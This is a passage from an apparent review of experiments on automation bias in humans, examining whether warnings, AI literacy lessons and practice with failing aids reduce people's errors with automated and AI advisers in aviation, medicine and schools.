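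A plausible reason why instruction would work better against commission errors is that a wrong directive, like a false mark on a scan, gives people something specific to check. A missed event doesn't, so students had to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight to catch one. Those who learned about the errors also learned that they should do this, but it takes much more effort than checking a directive.

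However, the experiment was too small to show that instruction leaves omission errors unchanged. If the lesson reduced them by a third, the same proportion as commission errors, an experiment with 32 crews in each group and the spread that Skitka reports would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. The reduction would have had to be about two-thirds for an 80% chance.

Expecting the aid to make mistakes may help protect people. In Skitka's first experiment, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid's directives were wrong made fewer commission errors (correlation −0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35). But they gave these estimates after the flights, and students who had caught more of the aid's mistakes would naturally have thought it made more.

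### Training airline crews

In 2001 Mosier and colleagues reported a related experiment with experienced airline pilots, who flew in two-person crews. Training about automation bias had no effect on their errors. This result supports the 2010 review more strongly than the student experiment does, and its participants were the kind of people airlines would train.

One explanation is that the experienced pilots, unlike the students, had formed habits over years of work with reliable automation, and a short lesson can't undo those habits. The pilots may also have already known most of what the training covered. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false warning in 1998 had heard about the other signs of a fire and still acted without them, so their problem was probably not a lack of information.

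The crews may also have benefited too little for the experiment to detect. The student experiment barely detected its effect with 32 crews in each group, and simulator studies of professional crews are usually much smaller. With 12 crews in each group, for example, an experiment would have about a 40% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the students', assuming that the crews' errors varied as much. These two experiments therefore do not show that training is useless for experienced pilots, but they also give airlines no good evidence that a lesson about automation bias would make their crews safer.

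### More practice and attention training

Another possibility is to give operators more practice instead of more information. In 2001, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman found that up to 60 minutes of manual practice on a simulated flight task did not help people notice when automation later failed at that task.

Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, tested practice with the automation instead. They gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of practice. The participants then spent an hour keeping a target centered and managing fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. Those with 30 minutes of practice detected 49.1% of the automation's failures, and those with 60 minutes detected 50.8%.

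The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to 11 percentage points for this difference. A large benefit from the second half hour is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is possible. The study can't show what effect the first half hour had, because everyone had at least that much.

People who practiced longer reacted faster to the failures they detected and managed their fuel better, but they were not noticeably better at catching the automation's failures. The instructions may have contributed to this, because the researchers told participants to pay attention only to the tracking and fuel tasks while also expecting them to detect any failures on the gauges.

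The automation's behavior mattered much more than the amount of practice. When it consistently handled 87.5% of malfunctions, participants detected 40.9% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% every 10 minutes, they detected 59.1%. People apparently checked the automation more when they had reason to, which is also the idea behind failure-exposure training.

In 2000, Metzger and colleagues tried to reduce complacency by training how operators manage their attention. They used variable-priority training, in which people practice several tasks at once while the trainer changes the priority of each task. Operators who learn to shift their attention deliberately might then reserve some for the automated task. The experiment found only a trend toward less complacency, which could have been due to chance.

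### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

The lessons in these experiments were short, so longer and more relevant training might work better. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

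Between June and August 2025, the physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult conventional resources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

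Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong recommendations scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis highest in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages probably understate the harm from wrong advice, since they also include the cases with right advice. If the six cases were about equally hard, and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

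The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. It randomized only the advice, and every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course would have halved the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on the same cases, and achieved nothing if they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did.

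The 14 points don't measure excess error either, because the comparison group had correct advice to help it. A trial to measure the course's value would randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups a mixture of correct and incorrect advice. It would also need a group working without AI to measure excess error.

### A lesson that made students reject good advice

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomized which students received a lesson. Of the 36 Estonian high school students they analyzed, 19 read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes, while 17 read only a general introduction. ChatGPT then answered eight math puzzles, half of them incorrectly, and the students decided whether to use its answers.

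| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The fall in accepting right answers was statistically significant, but the fall in accepting wrong answers was not. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They may even have become worse at this, as the last row suggests, but the study is too small to establish it.

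If these estimates were accurate, the lesson would do more harm than good with most aids in use. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. People who took the lesson would accept about 7 fewer wrong recommendations but reject about 160 more right ones. The lesson would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did more than about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a warning that an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, but probably not of most office work.

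The study may exaggerate how often students ignored good advice, because those who declined ChatGPT's answer then chose from a list that no longer contained it. A student who declined a correct answer to work out the puzzle first could not return to it. Puppart and Aru counted this as ignoring good advice, but in ordinary use it could be a way of checking the answer.

Puppart and Aru excluded five participants who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This probably removed some careless students from the lesson group only, which should also have favored the lesson, but the lesson still showed no clear benefit.

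Students also often failed to find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice. Across both groups, they rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then solved the puzzle only 22 times. A lesson about AI can give people a reason to doubt an answer, but they still need enough skill at the task to find a better one.

### Less trust or better judgment

Other studies also suggest that it is easier to lower people's trust in AI than to teach them when to trust it. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, members of the German research center TRR 318, ran two experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. According to the center, encouraging participants to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

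In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on people seeking health information, explaining the risks of language models lowered participants' trust but did not make them more confident overall about when to rely on the models. People who already knew more about AI did gain confidence in their decisions, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. The explanation may have made the people who most needed it more wary without teaching them what to watch for. Greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and these results don't show whether either group followed less wrong advice.

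*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results from experiments in which participants talked with a language model that was trying to change their views. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a general warning first. But resisting persuasion is a different task from catching an error. Someone who becomes harder to persuade of anything will resist true claims as well as false ones, just as Puppart and Aru's students rejected more right answers.

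Some lessons may avoid this problem. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. With such a warning, people can tell when to be careful and need not distrust the AI everywhere. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text about AI reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. Short general lessons can therefore work, and the results of these studies could differ because of the text, the task, the participants or chance.

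### Learning to use the aid

Training people to get more out of an aid could make them trust it too much. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with information from interviews.

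Consultants answered correctly 84.5% of the time without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60.0% with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. The overview may have made consultants more confident in GPT-4 without helping them see that this problem was beyond it. If the researchers divided the consultants equally, each group had about 126 people, so the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. But the result is a reason not to assume that any training in AI will make people more careful.

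A two-hour workshop for French middle school students had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 students who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not. The students learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

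Two days later, the students used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. For complete prompts, the rates were 74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their accuracy in judging the chatbot's answers also differed more between complete and poor prompts, and they did modestly better on the problems overall.

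This pattern looks more like better judgment than general distrust, but the evidence is weaker than that from a randomized trial. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may have differed from the others in ability or teaching. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the workshop look more effective if these students were weaker or less motivated. The comparison of follow-up questions covers only students who had accepted a poor prompt, and the workshop may have changed which students accepted one.

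The study also measured something broader than automation bias. Accepting a poor prompt differs from following wrong advice, and an incomplete answer may be easier to question than a complete but false one. The workshop did not teach students to check facts against outside sources, which an operator would often have to do to catch a wrong recommendation.

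## Practising with an aid that fails

People can also learn that an aid makes mistakes by encountering some in training. Supporters of failure-exposure training argue that this works where warnings don't, because trainees see for themselves what happens when they rely on an aid that is wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments by Dietrich Manzey, co-author of the 2010 review, and colleagues in Berlin. In one, 80% of students who had only been told that an aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed, compared with 18% of students who had practiced with an aid that missed some faults. But this practice made no visible difference to how often students accepted the aid's wrong diagnoses.

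### Training on a simulated spacecraft

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems keep cabin conditions, such as oxygen and pressure, within set limits. They need no help until there is a fault, such as a leaking or jammed valve. The operator then has to work out the cause, order the right repair and control the faulty subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes.

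When an automated aid detects a fault, it turns on an alarm, names the cause and recommends what to do. It can fail by giving no alarm, which may lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong cause, which may lead to a commission error. Operators can catch both failures by checking tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after 10 seconds. The clicks record what each person checked, so the researchers don't have to rely on people's own accounts. Two side tasks, one of which is to write down a reading every minute, compete for the operator's attention.

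In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with faults the aid missed would help. The 24 participants were engineering students who attended two four-hour sessions on different days.

1. On the first day, all the students learned to find and manage faults by hand.
2. On the second day, they learned to use the aid. The researchers told all of them that it could fail and warned them to cross-check it.
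3. The students then practiced with the aid on ten faults. For half of them, it handled all ten correctly. For the other half, it missed two. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.
4. In the test, all the students worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th, but handled the others correctly.

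Because both groups received the warning, the comparison shows what practice with failures adds to it.

### The first miss and the second

The table shows how many students overlooked each fault that the aid missed. The counts follow from the percentages that Bahner and colleagues report.

| | Practiced with missed faults | Received only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First miss | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
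| Second miss | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

At the first miss, the risk ratio is 0.23 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.83). Practice with failures therefore probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The warning-only group should have had 12 members, since the researchers excluded only one student, apparently from the other group. The first comparison is therefore missing two of its members, and the second is missing three. Even if the two missing from the first comparison had caught the fault, 67% of the group would still have overlooked it, and the difference would still be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04).

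The students who had practiced with failures also opened more readings before faults occurred in the test. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid was silent, they opened about 19 readings per minute, compared with about 14 in the other group.

By the second miss, the difference in errors had almost disappeared because the warning-only group had improved. These students seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. An easier second fault probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the trained group did no better on it than on the first. This is a clear example of the first-failure effect, and it suggests that the main benefit of failure-exposure training is that people meet their first failure where it harms nobody. That matters a great deal if a first failure at work could kill someone, but much less if new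 staff will meet several harmless failures in their first week anyway.

The two groups had different information about how often the aid failed, so the result does not show that experience is better than information in general. By Laplace's rule, a student who had seen the aid miss two faults out of ten should have estimated a 25% chance that it would miss the next one, while a student who had seen it handle all ten should have estimated about 8%. The true rate in the test was 14%. The warning gave no figure, and a more specific warning, such as "this aid misses about one fault in seven", might have achieved some of the same benefit. The trained students also kept a log and received feedback on the faults they had overlooked, which may have encouraged them to look for faults more actively.

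### Protection against one kind of failure

Practice with missed faults did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. On the first nine faults of the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to the diagnosis.

An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found the reverse. In training, the aid failed by giving wrong diagnoses, and people who had experienced these failures went on to check its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures could occur. But an exploratory analysis found that they checked no more than the others while the aid was silent.

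| Failures during practice | Checking of the aid's diagnoses | Checking while the aid was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | More | No more |
| Missed faults | No more | About a third more |

The earlier experiment is better evidence about checking than about errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the 24 participants, only five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference in errors between them could be statistically significant only if all five were in the group whose aid had not failed in training.

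In the experiment with missed faults, about 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, at almost the same rate in both groups. By then, everyone had worked through two real misses by the alarm during the test, but most still accepted the bad diagnosis. The students who rejected it had been more careful on the first nine faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who later accepted it. Students who had made an omission error were no more likely than others to make a commission error.

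These results make sense if avoiding the two errors depends on different habits. As in Skitka's experiments, catching a fault that the aid missed takes constant monitoring, while catching a wrong diagnosis takes a specific check. A trainee who learns that the alarm is unreliable has a reason to monitor more, but not necessarily to check diagnoses more.

Bahner and colleagues consider this separation desirable, because people who distrust only the function that failed can still benefit from the ones that work. But it also means training must include failures of every function. They note that a 1996 study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to others, so the separation may not hold for every aid.

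The evidence that practice with misses does not reduce commission errors is also weak. With only 11 students in one group and 12 in the other, an equal split could easily occur even if the true difference were 30 percentage points. However, in a later experiment with a similar simulation, people who had trained with missed faults also showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

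### A single wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues' 2012 article includes a larger experiment, with 88 engineering students, that tested whether seeing an aid give one wrong diagnosis protects people against following the next. To take part, the students had to pass a 45-minute test of their skill without the aid, according to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). All of them then practiced briefly with an aid that was always right, and were told that it was reliable but not perfect.

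For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the main session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one that served as the test. The other students had the same schedule without the early failure. The session ended after one or four half-hour blocks, but the researchers told everyone to expect five so that nobody could guess when the end was near.

The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

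| Correct diagnoses before the test | Early failure | No early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Total | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |

The risk ratio of 0.22 is almost the same as the one for missed faults, but this error was less common, so the gap between the groups was 16 percentage points instead of 62. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.05 to 0.97, so the true benefit could be very small. If one more student in the early-failure group had accepted the wrong diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

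Nearly all of the benefit appeared among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the session began. Among those who had seen 20, the groups differed by one student. The benefit may have faded, or the pattern may be due to chance, since these comparisons involve only 22 students per group.

The students' checking gives more reason to think that the lesson lasted through the session. Among those who worked for the full two hours, students whose aid had failed early opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not shrink noticeably over that time.

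### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain these results with two feedback loops. In the first, each correct output raises an operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less. Skipping a check rarely does harm because the aid is usually right, and this encourages the operator to skip more. In the second, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected the second loop to be much stronger, so that one failure could outweigh many successes.

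Trust ratings rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failures, and fell sharply among those who had just seen one. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from a single early failure. But the students who had seen an early failure kept checking nearly everything even as their trust returned, which suggests that a failure can change people's habits for longer than it changes their opinion of the aid.

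The researchers conclude that both loops also affected checking and errors, but their results support this only for the second loop. Students who saw no early failure did not check significantly less as the session went on. Across both groups, six of the 44 students tested after five correct diagnoses made the error, compared with five of the 44 tested after 20, so a long run of correct outputs did not visibly increase errors. This is only weak evidence against the worry that familiarity with a reliable aid makes people careless, because the longest session lasted two hours and, as Manzey and colleagues point out, such effects usually develop over months or years at work.

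### Looking but not seeing

Training that makes people check more will not prevent every commission error, because some people check everything and still accept the wrong answer. In another experiment in the 2012 article, 18 of 42 students (43%) followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Only one of 14 students working without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the error rate was about 36 percentage points higher with the aid. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that its diagnosis was wrong.

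Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who followed the aid spent no longer on each reading than when its diagnoses were correct. They seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

They examined this more closely in the experiment with 88 students. As soon as each student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis:

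- six had not opened all the necessary readings;
- four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed;
- one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. By contrast, only four of the 77 students who caught the aid's mistake could not recall everything they had checked.

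Faulty memory could explain some of this difference. The students answered after making their decision, and someone who had just accepted a diagnosis might remember readings that would fit it. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false warning also remembered signs of fire that had never been there. The timing data are harder to explain this way because the computer recorded them during the task.

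If people can look at a reading without taking it in, an instructor can't take a complete set of checks as proof that a trainee is verifying the aid's advice. Having trainees state what a reading should be before they open it might make a mismatch harder to overlook, but none of these experiments tested this. Only two students made the error after an early failure, too few to tell whether seeing the aid fail makes people pay more attention to what they check.

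### Showing people where an AI adviser fails

The AutoCAMS aid has only a few functions, so an instructor can easily show trainees how each one fails. But an AI adviser that answers open-ended questions can be wrong in far more ways. If people learn only about the kinds of failure they encounter, a few random mistakes during training may not protect them against other kinds.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a way to choose which mistakes trainees practise on. The method assumes that people start with a general idea of when to trust an AI, and that each example they work through changes this idea only for similar cases. The researchers use a mathematical model of this assumption to select a series of examples. Trainees work through them under conditions like those in which they will use the AI, and receive feedback.

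The researchers tested the method on crowdworkers who answered questions about passages of text with an AI's help. Although the researchers had chosen the training examples to show where the AI tended to be wrong, only about half of the people who were trained worked this out correctly. Those who did performed better as a result. But they may also have been more attentive or more able, so the difference in performance between them and the rest probably overstates the effect of the training.

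Puppart and Aru's students also read about examples of an AI's mistakes, but the crowdworkers had to make decisions themselves. Their examples could also teach them where to trust the AI, as well as where to doubt it.

### Professionals

The participants in these experiments were students and crowdworkers, and it is unclear whether professionals would benefit as much. Professionals are better at recognizing a wrong answer once they look into it, which could make failure-exposure training more effective for them. But many of them have already seen their aids fail. If people learn about as much from one real failure as from the training, as the second miss in the AutoCAMS experiment suggests, these professionals may gain little from the training.

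In medicine, researchers have recommended such training without showing how well it works. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. It suggests combining them with habits such as assessing the patient before seeing the AI's advice and pausing when that advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limitations early, because they are the most vulnerable to automation bias.

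Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they showed clinicians examples of an AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses before the knee-scan study. But they showed the examples to everyone, so we can't tell whether the examples helped. A proper trial would randomly assign clinicians to practise with an AI that sometimes fails or with one that doesn't, and give both groups the same warning.

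### Rejecting correct advice

Seeing an aid fail could also make people reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, as opposed to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

Some evidence suggests that people can overreact to an AI's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which people's trust in an AI fell significantly after they saw it make errors, even though it was still performing within expected bounds. But lower trust does not always lead people to reject good advice. In the 88-student experiment, students who saw the aid fail early trusted it less but spent about as long as the others deciding whether to accept its diagnoses.

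*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at what people did after an AI recommendation that they probably considered an obvious mistake, meaning they had been at least 90% sure of an answer, saw the AI contradict it and barely changed their estimate. On the next task, they adjusted their estimate after seeing the AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But most of this evidence came from people who seldom adjusted their estimates anyway, and the results were mixed once the analysis controlled for such differences.

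Even a small increase in under-reliance could cancel out the benefit of training when an aid is usually right. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses and 10 are wrong. If training lowers the share of wrong diagnoses that people accept from 20.5% to 4.5%, as the early failure did in the AutoCAMS experiment, it prevents about 1.6 errors. If it also makes people reject two more of the 990 correct diagnoses, it causes more mistakes than it prevents. The training could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

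The AutoCAMS experiments do not test this risk well. The researchers counted the wrong diagnoses that students accepted, but did not report whether students who had seen failures rejected more correct diagnoses. The simulation also makes it easy to avoid rejecting a correct diagnosis, because a suspicious student can usually find out whether it is right by opening two to four readings. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of an ambiguous scan may have no such decisive check, and may have to choose between the AI's judgment and their own. Practice with a failing aid could then simply make people trust themselves more, which helps only if they are right more often than the aid when the two disagree.

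## How long training effects last and how far they transfer

Most experiments on failure-exposure training test people within hours, but someone who works with a reliable aid may wait months for its next failure. By then they may have forgotten what they learned, or come to believe after a long run of correct advice that the aid no longer needs checking. The next failure may also be unlike any they practiced on. No one appears to have measured automation-bias errors more than a week after training, so we know very little about how well it protects people after a month or a year.

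### One week later

The experiment with the one-week gap had 45 participants. They spent three and a half hours learning to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that detected, diagnosed and repaired faults. During training, the aid was always right for some participants, gave others wrong diagnoses, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone worked with the simulation for three hours, during which the aid both missed faults and gave wrong diagnoses.

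In the delayed test, people who had trained with faults the aid missed were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The same was true in the same-day test by Bahner and colleagues, so forgetting is probably not the cause. Automation bias also caused many more errors in the delayed test when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. This is a reason to train with wrong diagnoses if there is time to practice only one kind of failure.

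The trust results are more informative about the effect of time. Training had left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid. These differences seem to have lasted through the week before the test, but they disappeared during its three hours, when everyone met the same failures. If errors follow the same pattern, what people experience at work after training may matter more than how long ago they trained.

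To measure forgetting directly, researchers would have to train everyone the same way, then test some people immediately and others later. This would take more participants than most of these experiments have had. If people accepted 20% of wrong diagnoses right after training and 50% a few months later, researchers who tested each person on one wrong diagnosis would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even this large loss. The one-week experiment had about 15 people for each kind of training, if the groups were equal.

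### After a long run of correct advice

Over a few hours, correct advice does not seem to undo the effect of training or of seeing an early failure. In the 88-student experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure kept checking nearly everything over the next 20 correct diagnoses, even as their trust returned. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, trained students' extra monitoring also did not noticeably decline over nine faults that the aid handled correctly.

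Another experiment, with less encouraging results, had forty people train for three hours with an aid that was right either always or half the time. In the test, which lasted two and a half hours, the aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Training with the unreliable aid had no strong effect on performance or complacency. People became complacent when the aid they were using at the time was highly reliable.

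These results may differ because people learned different things from the failures they saw. Manzey and colleagues' students saw the aid fail at the start of the session in which they used it, and had no reason to think it had changed. In the 40-person experiment, some people moved from an aid that was wrong half the time to one that was never wrong. Their training no longer matched the aid they were using, so it was reasonable for them to check less. But an operator can't easily tell an aid that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand uses.

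A long run of correct outputs could weaken the effect of training even if nobody forgot anything. Suppose one operator saw the aid fail on two of ten training faults and another saw it fail on none. By Laplace's rule, after *n* correct outputs in a row at work, the first should put the chance that the next output is wrong at 3/(*n* + 12) and the second at 1/(*n* + 12), so the gap between their estimates shrinks as *n* grows.

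| Correct outputs since training | Estimate after two failures in training | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The operator who saw failures always expects three times as many errors as the other operator. But after 1,000 correct outputs, both expect so few that neither has much reason to check. Reminding the first operator of the training would not change this, because that operator already remembers it. The real effect could fade faster than it does in the table, since operators who know that an instructor arranged the failures may not count them as evidence of how the aid performs at work.

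Laboratory sessions can't reproduce this situation. Slides from a National Academies workshop describe a "black swan" failure that occurs 0.1% of the time and that the typical user never encounters. Someone who consulted such an aid 20 times a week would see about one failure a year. In Manzey and colleagues' longest sessions without an early failure, the aid was wrong on one of 21 faults, a failure rate nearly 50 times as high. People who still check an aid after 20 correct diagnoses may no longer do so after 1,000.

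People may also check less information long before they stop checking altogether. In the other experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, students who worked with a reliable aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened more than 90% of those they needed to verify each diagnosis. Skipping the other readings is efficient as long as the aid fails in familiar ways, but a skipped reading could be the one that reveals a new kind of failure.

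Students were most likely to leave difficult checks incomplete. For the most complex faults, they had to adjust the system and watch how it responded to confirm the diagnosis. Those with the most automated version of the aid, which also carried out the repair, were especially likely to skip these steps. A training program that measures only whether people look at the right instruments could miss this problem.

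Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined what happens when an aid fails for the first time after a run of correct advice. Some participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process with the aid, while a control group worked without it. The aid was correct for several trials. On the next trial, it gave some participants wrong advice and others none.

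Wrong advice and missing advice both made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Several trials with perfect advice were therefore enough to make people vulnerable to these failures. The missing advice in this experiment was probably easier to handle than a missed alarm at work. Participants still had a diagnosis to make and could see that they had no help, whereas an operator whose alarm stays silent may not know anything is wrong.

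Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show when their confidence is lower. This could help after a long run of correct advice, because the signal appears when people need it and does not depend on what they remember from training. It would not help with errors the aid makes at high confidence.

### Failures unlike those in training

Practice with one kind of failure may not protect people against another, so instructors have tried to make training less predictable. One simulator experiment tested this approach with 20 airline pilots, who each practiced 14 runs with a failed engine or rudder in a light twin-engine aircraft.

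Half of the pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and practiced each problem in a block of similar runs. The others initially knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed the problems for this second group and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which an engine failed. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice.

All the pilots then faced a surprise that required them to combine what they had learned. One engine gradually lost most of its power after the aircraft began its takeoff run, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to realize that slowing down as usual could leave them unable to control the aircraft. No practice run had included a landing like this. Pilots who had trained with unpredictable failures understood the problem better and performed better.

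The experiment also included a test closer to automation bias. After takeoff, the displayed airspeed fell further and further below the true airspeed. Pilots could discover the error by checking the display against the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed, ground speed or response to the controls. Pilots who had trained with unpredictable failures did no better than the rest. Varied practice with engines and rudders apparently helped with a new combination of engine and rudder problems, but not noticeably with a false instrument reading. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

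Van Leeuwen (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, tested transfer with failures that affected an autopilot. Twenty private pilots trained for two hours in a flight simulator and took a one-hour test on the same day. The ten in the procedure group learned about each failure and the correct response before they encountered it. The ten in the problem-solving group had to work out what was wrong and learned the correct procedure only afterward. Both groups practiced each failure twice.

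The test contained four new failures and two that the pilots had already practiced. For five of the six, the table shows how many pilots could identify neither the failure nor its effect.

| Failure | Status | Problem-solving group | Procedure group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | New | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Aileron motor | New | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Compass sensor | New | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Air data computer | Practiced | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
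| Elevator motor | Practiced | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across the three new failures in the table, the problem-solving group was stumped 7 times out of 30 and the procedure group 8 times. Practice at diagnosing failures therefore gave pilots little or no advantage in recognizing new ones. More worrying, six of the 20 pilots did not recognize the elevator failure, although they had practiced it twice earlier that day and the task was almost identical. They may have forgotten it or never fully understood it, but either way the training did not last until the test.

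The GPS failure resembled the one on the Royal Majesty. The signal failed without warning shortly before a turn, and the autopilot kept flying straight. The pilots could still follow the route with radio beacons, but three pilots in the problem-solving group and five in the procedure group did not switch to them and ended up in the wrong place. This difference could easily be due to chance. Since 17 of the 20 pilots could identify the failure or its effect, some of those who went off course must have known something was wrong but not found the right response.

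An operator who quickly abandons a malfunctioning aid may be safe without having diagnosed the fault. After the aileron motor failed, the problem-solving group first adjusted the autopilot after a median of 12 seconds, compared with 31 seconds in the procedure group. The problem-solving group also switched the autopilot off sooner, which was the right response, although more of its members could not explain what had happened.

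Van Leeuwen's overall measures were how quickly pilots responded and how well they kept using the parts of the autopilot that still worked. The problem-solving group did better on new failures and the procedure group did better on practiced ones, by about half a standard deviation, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference of this size runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the true effect could be large or slightly harmful. An experiment would need about 64 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

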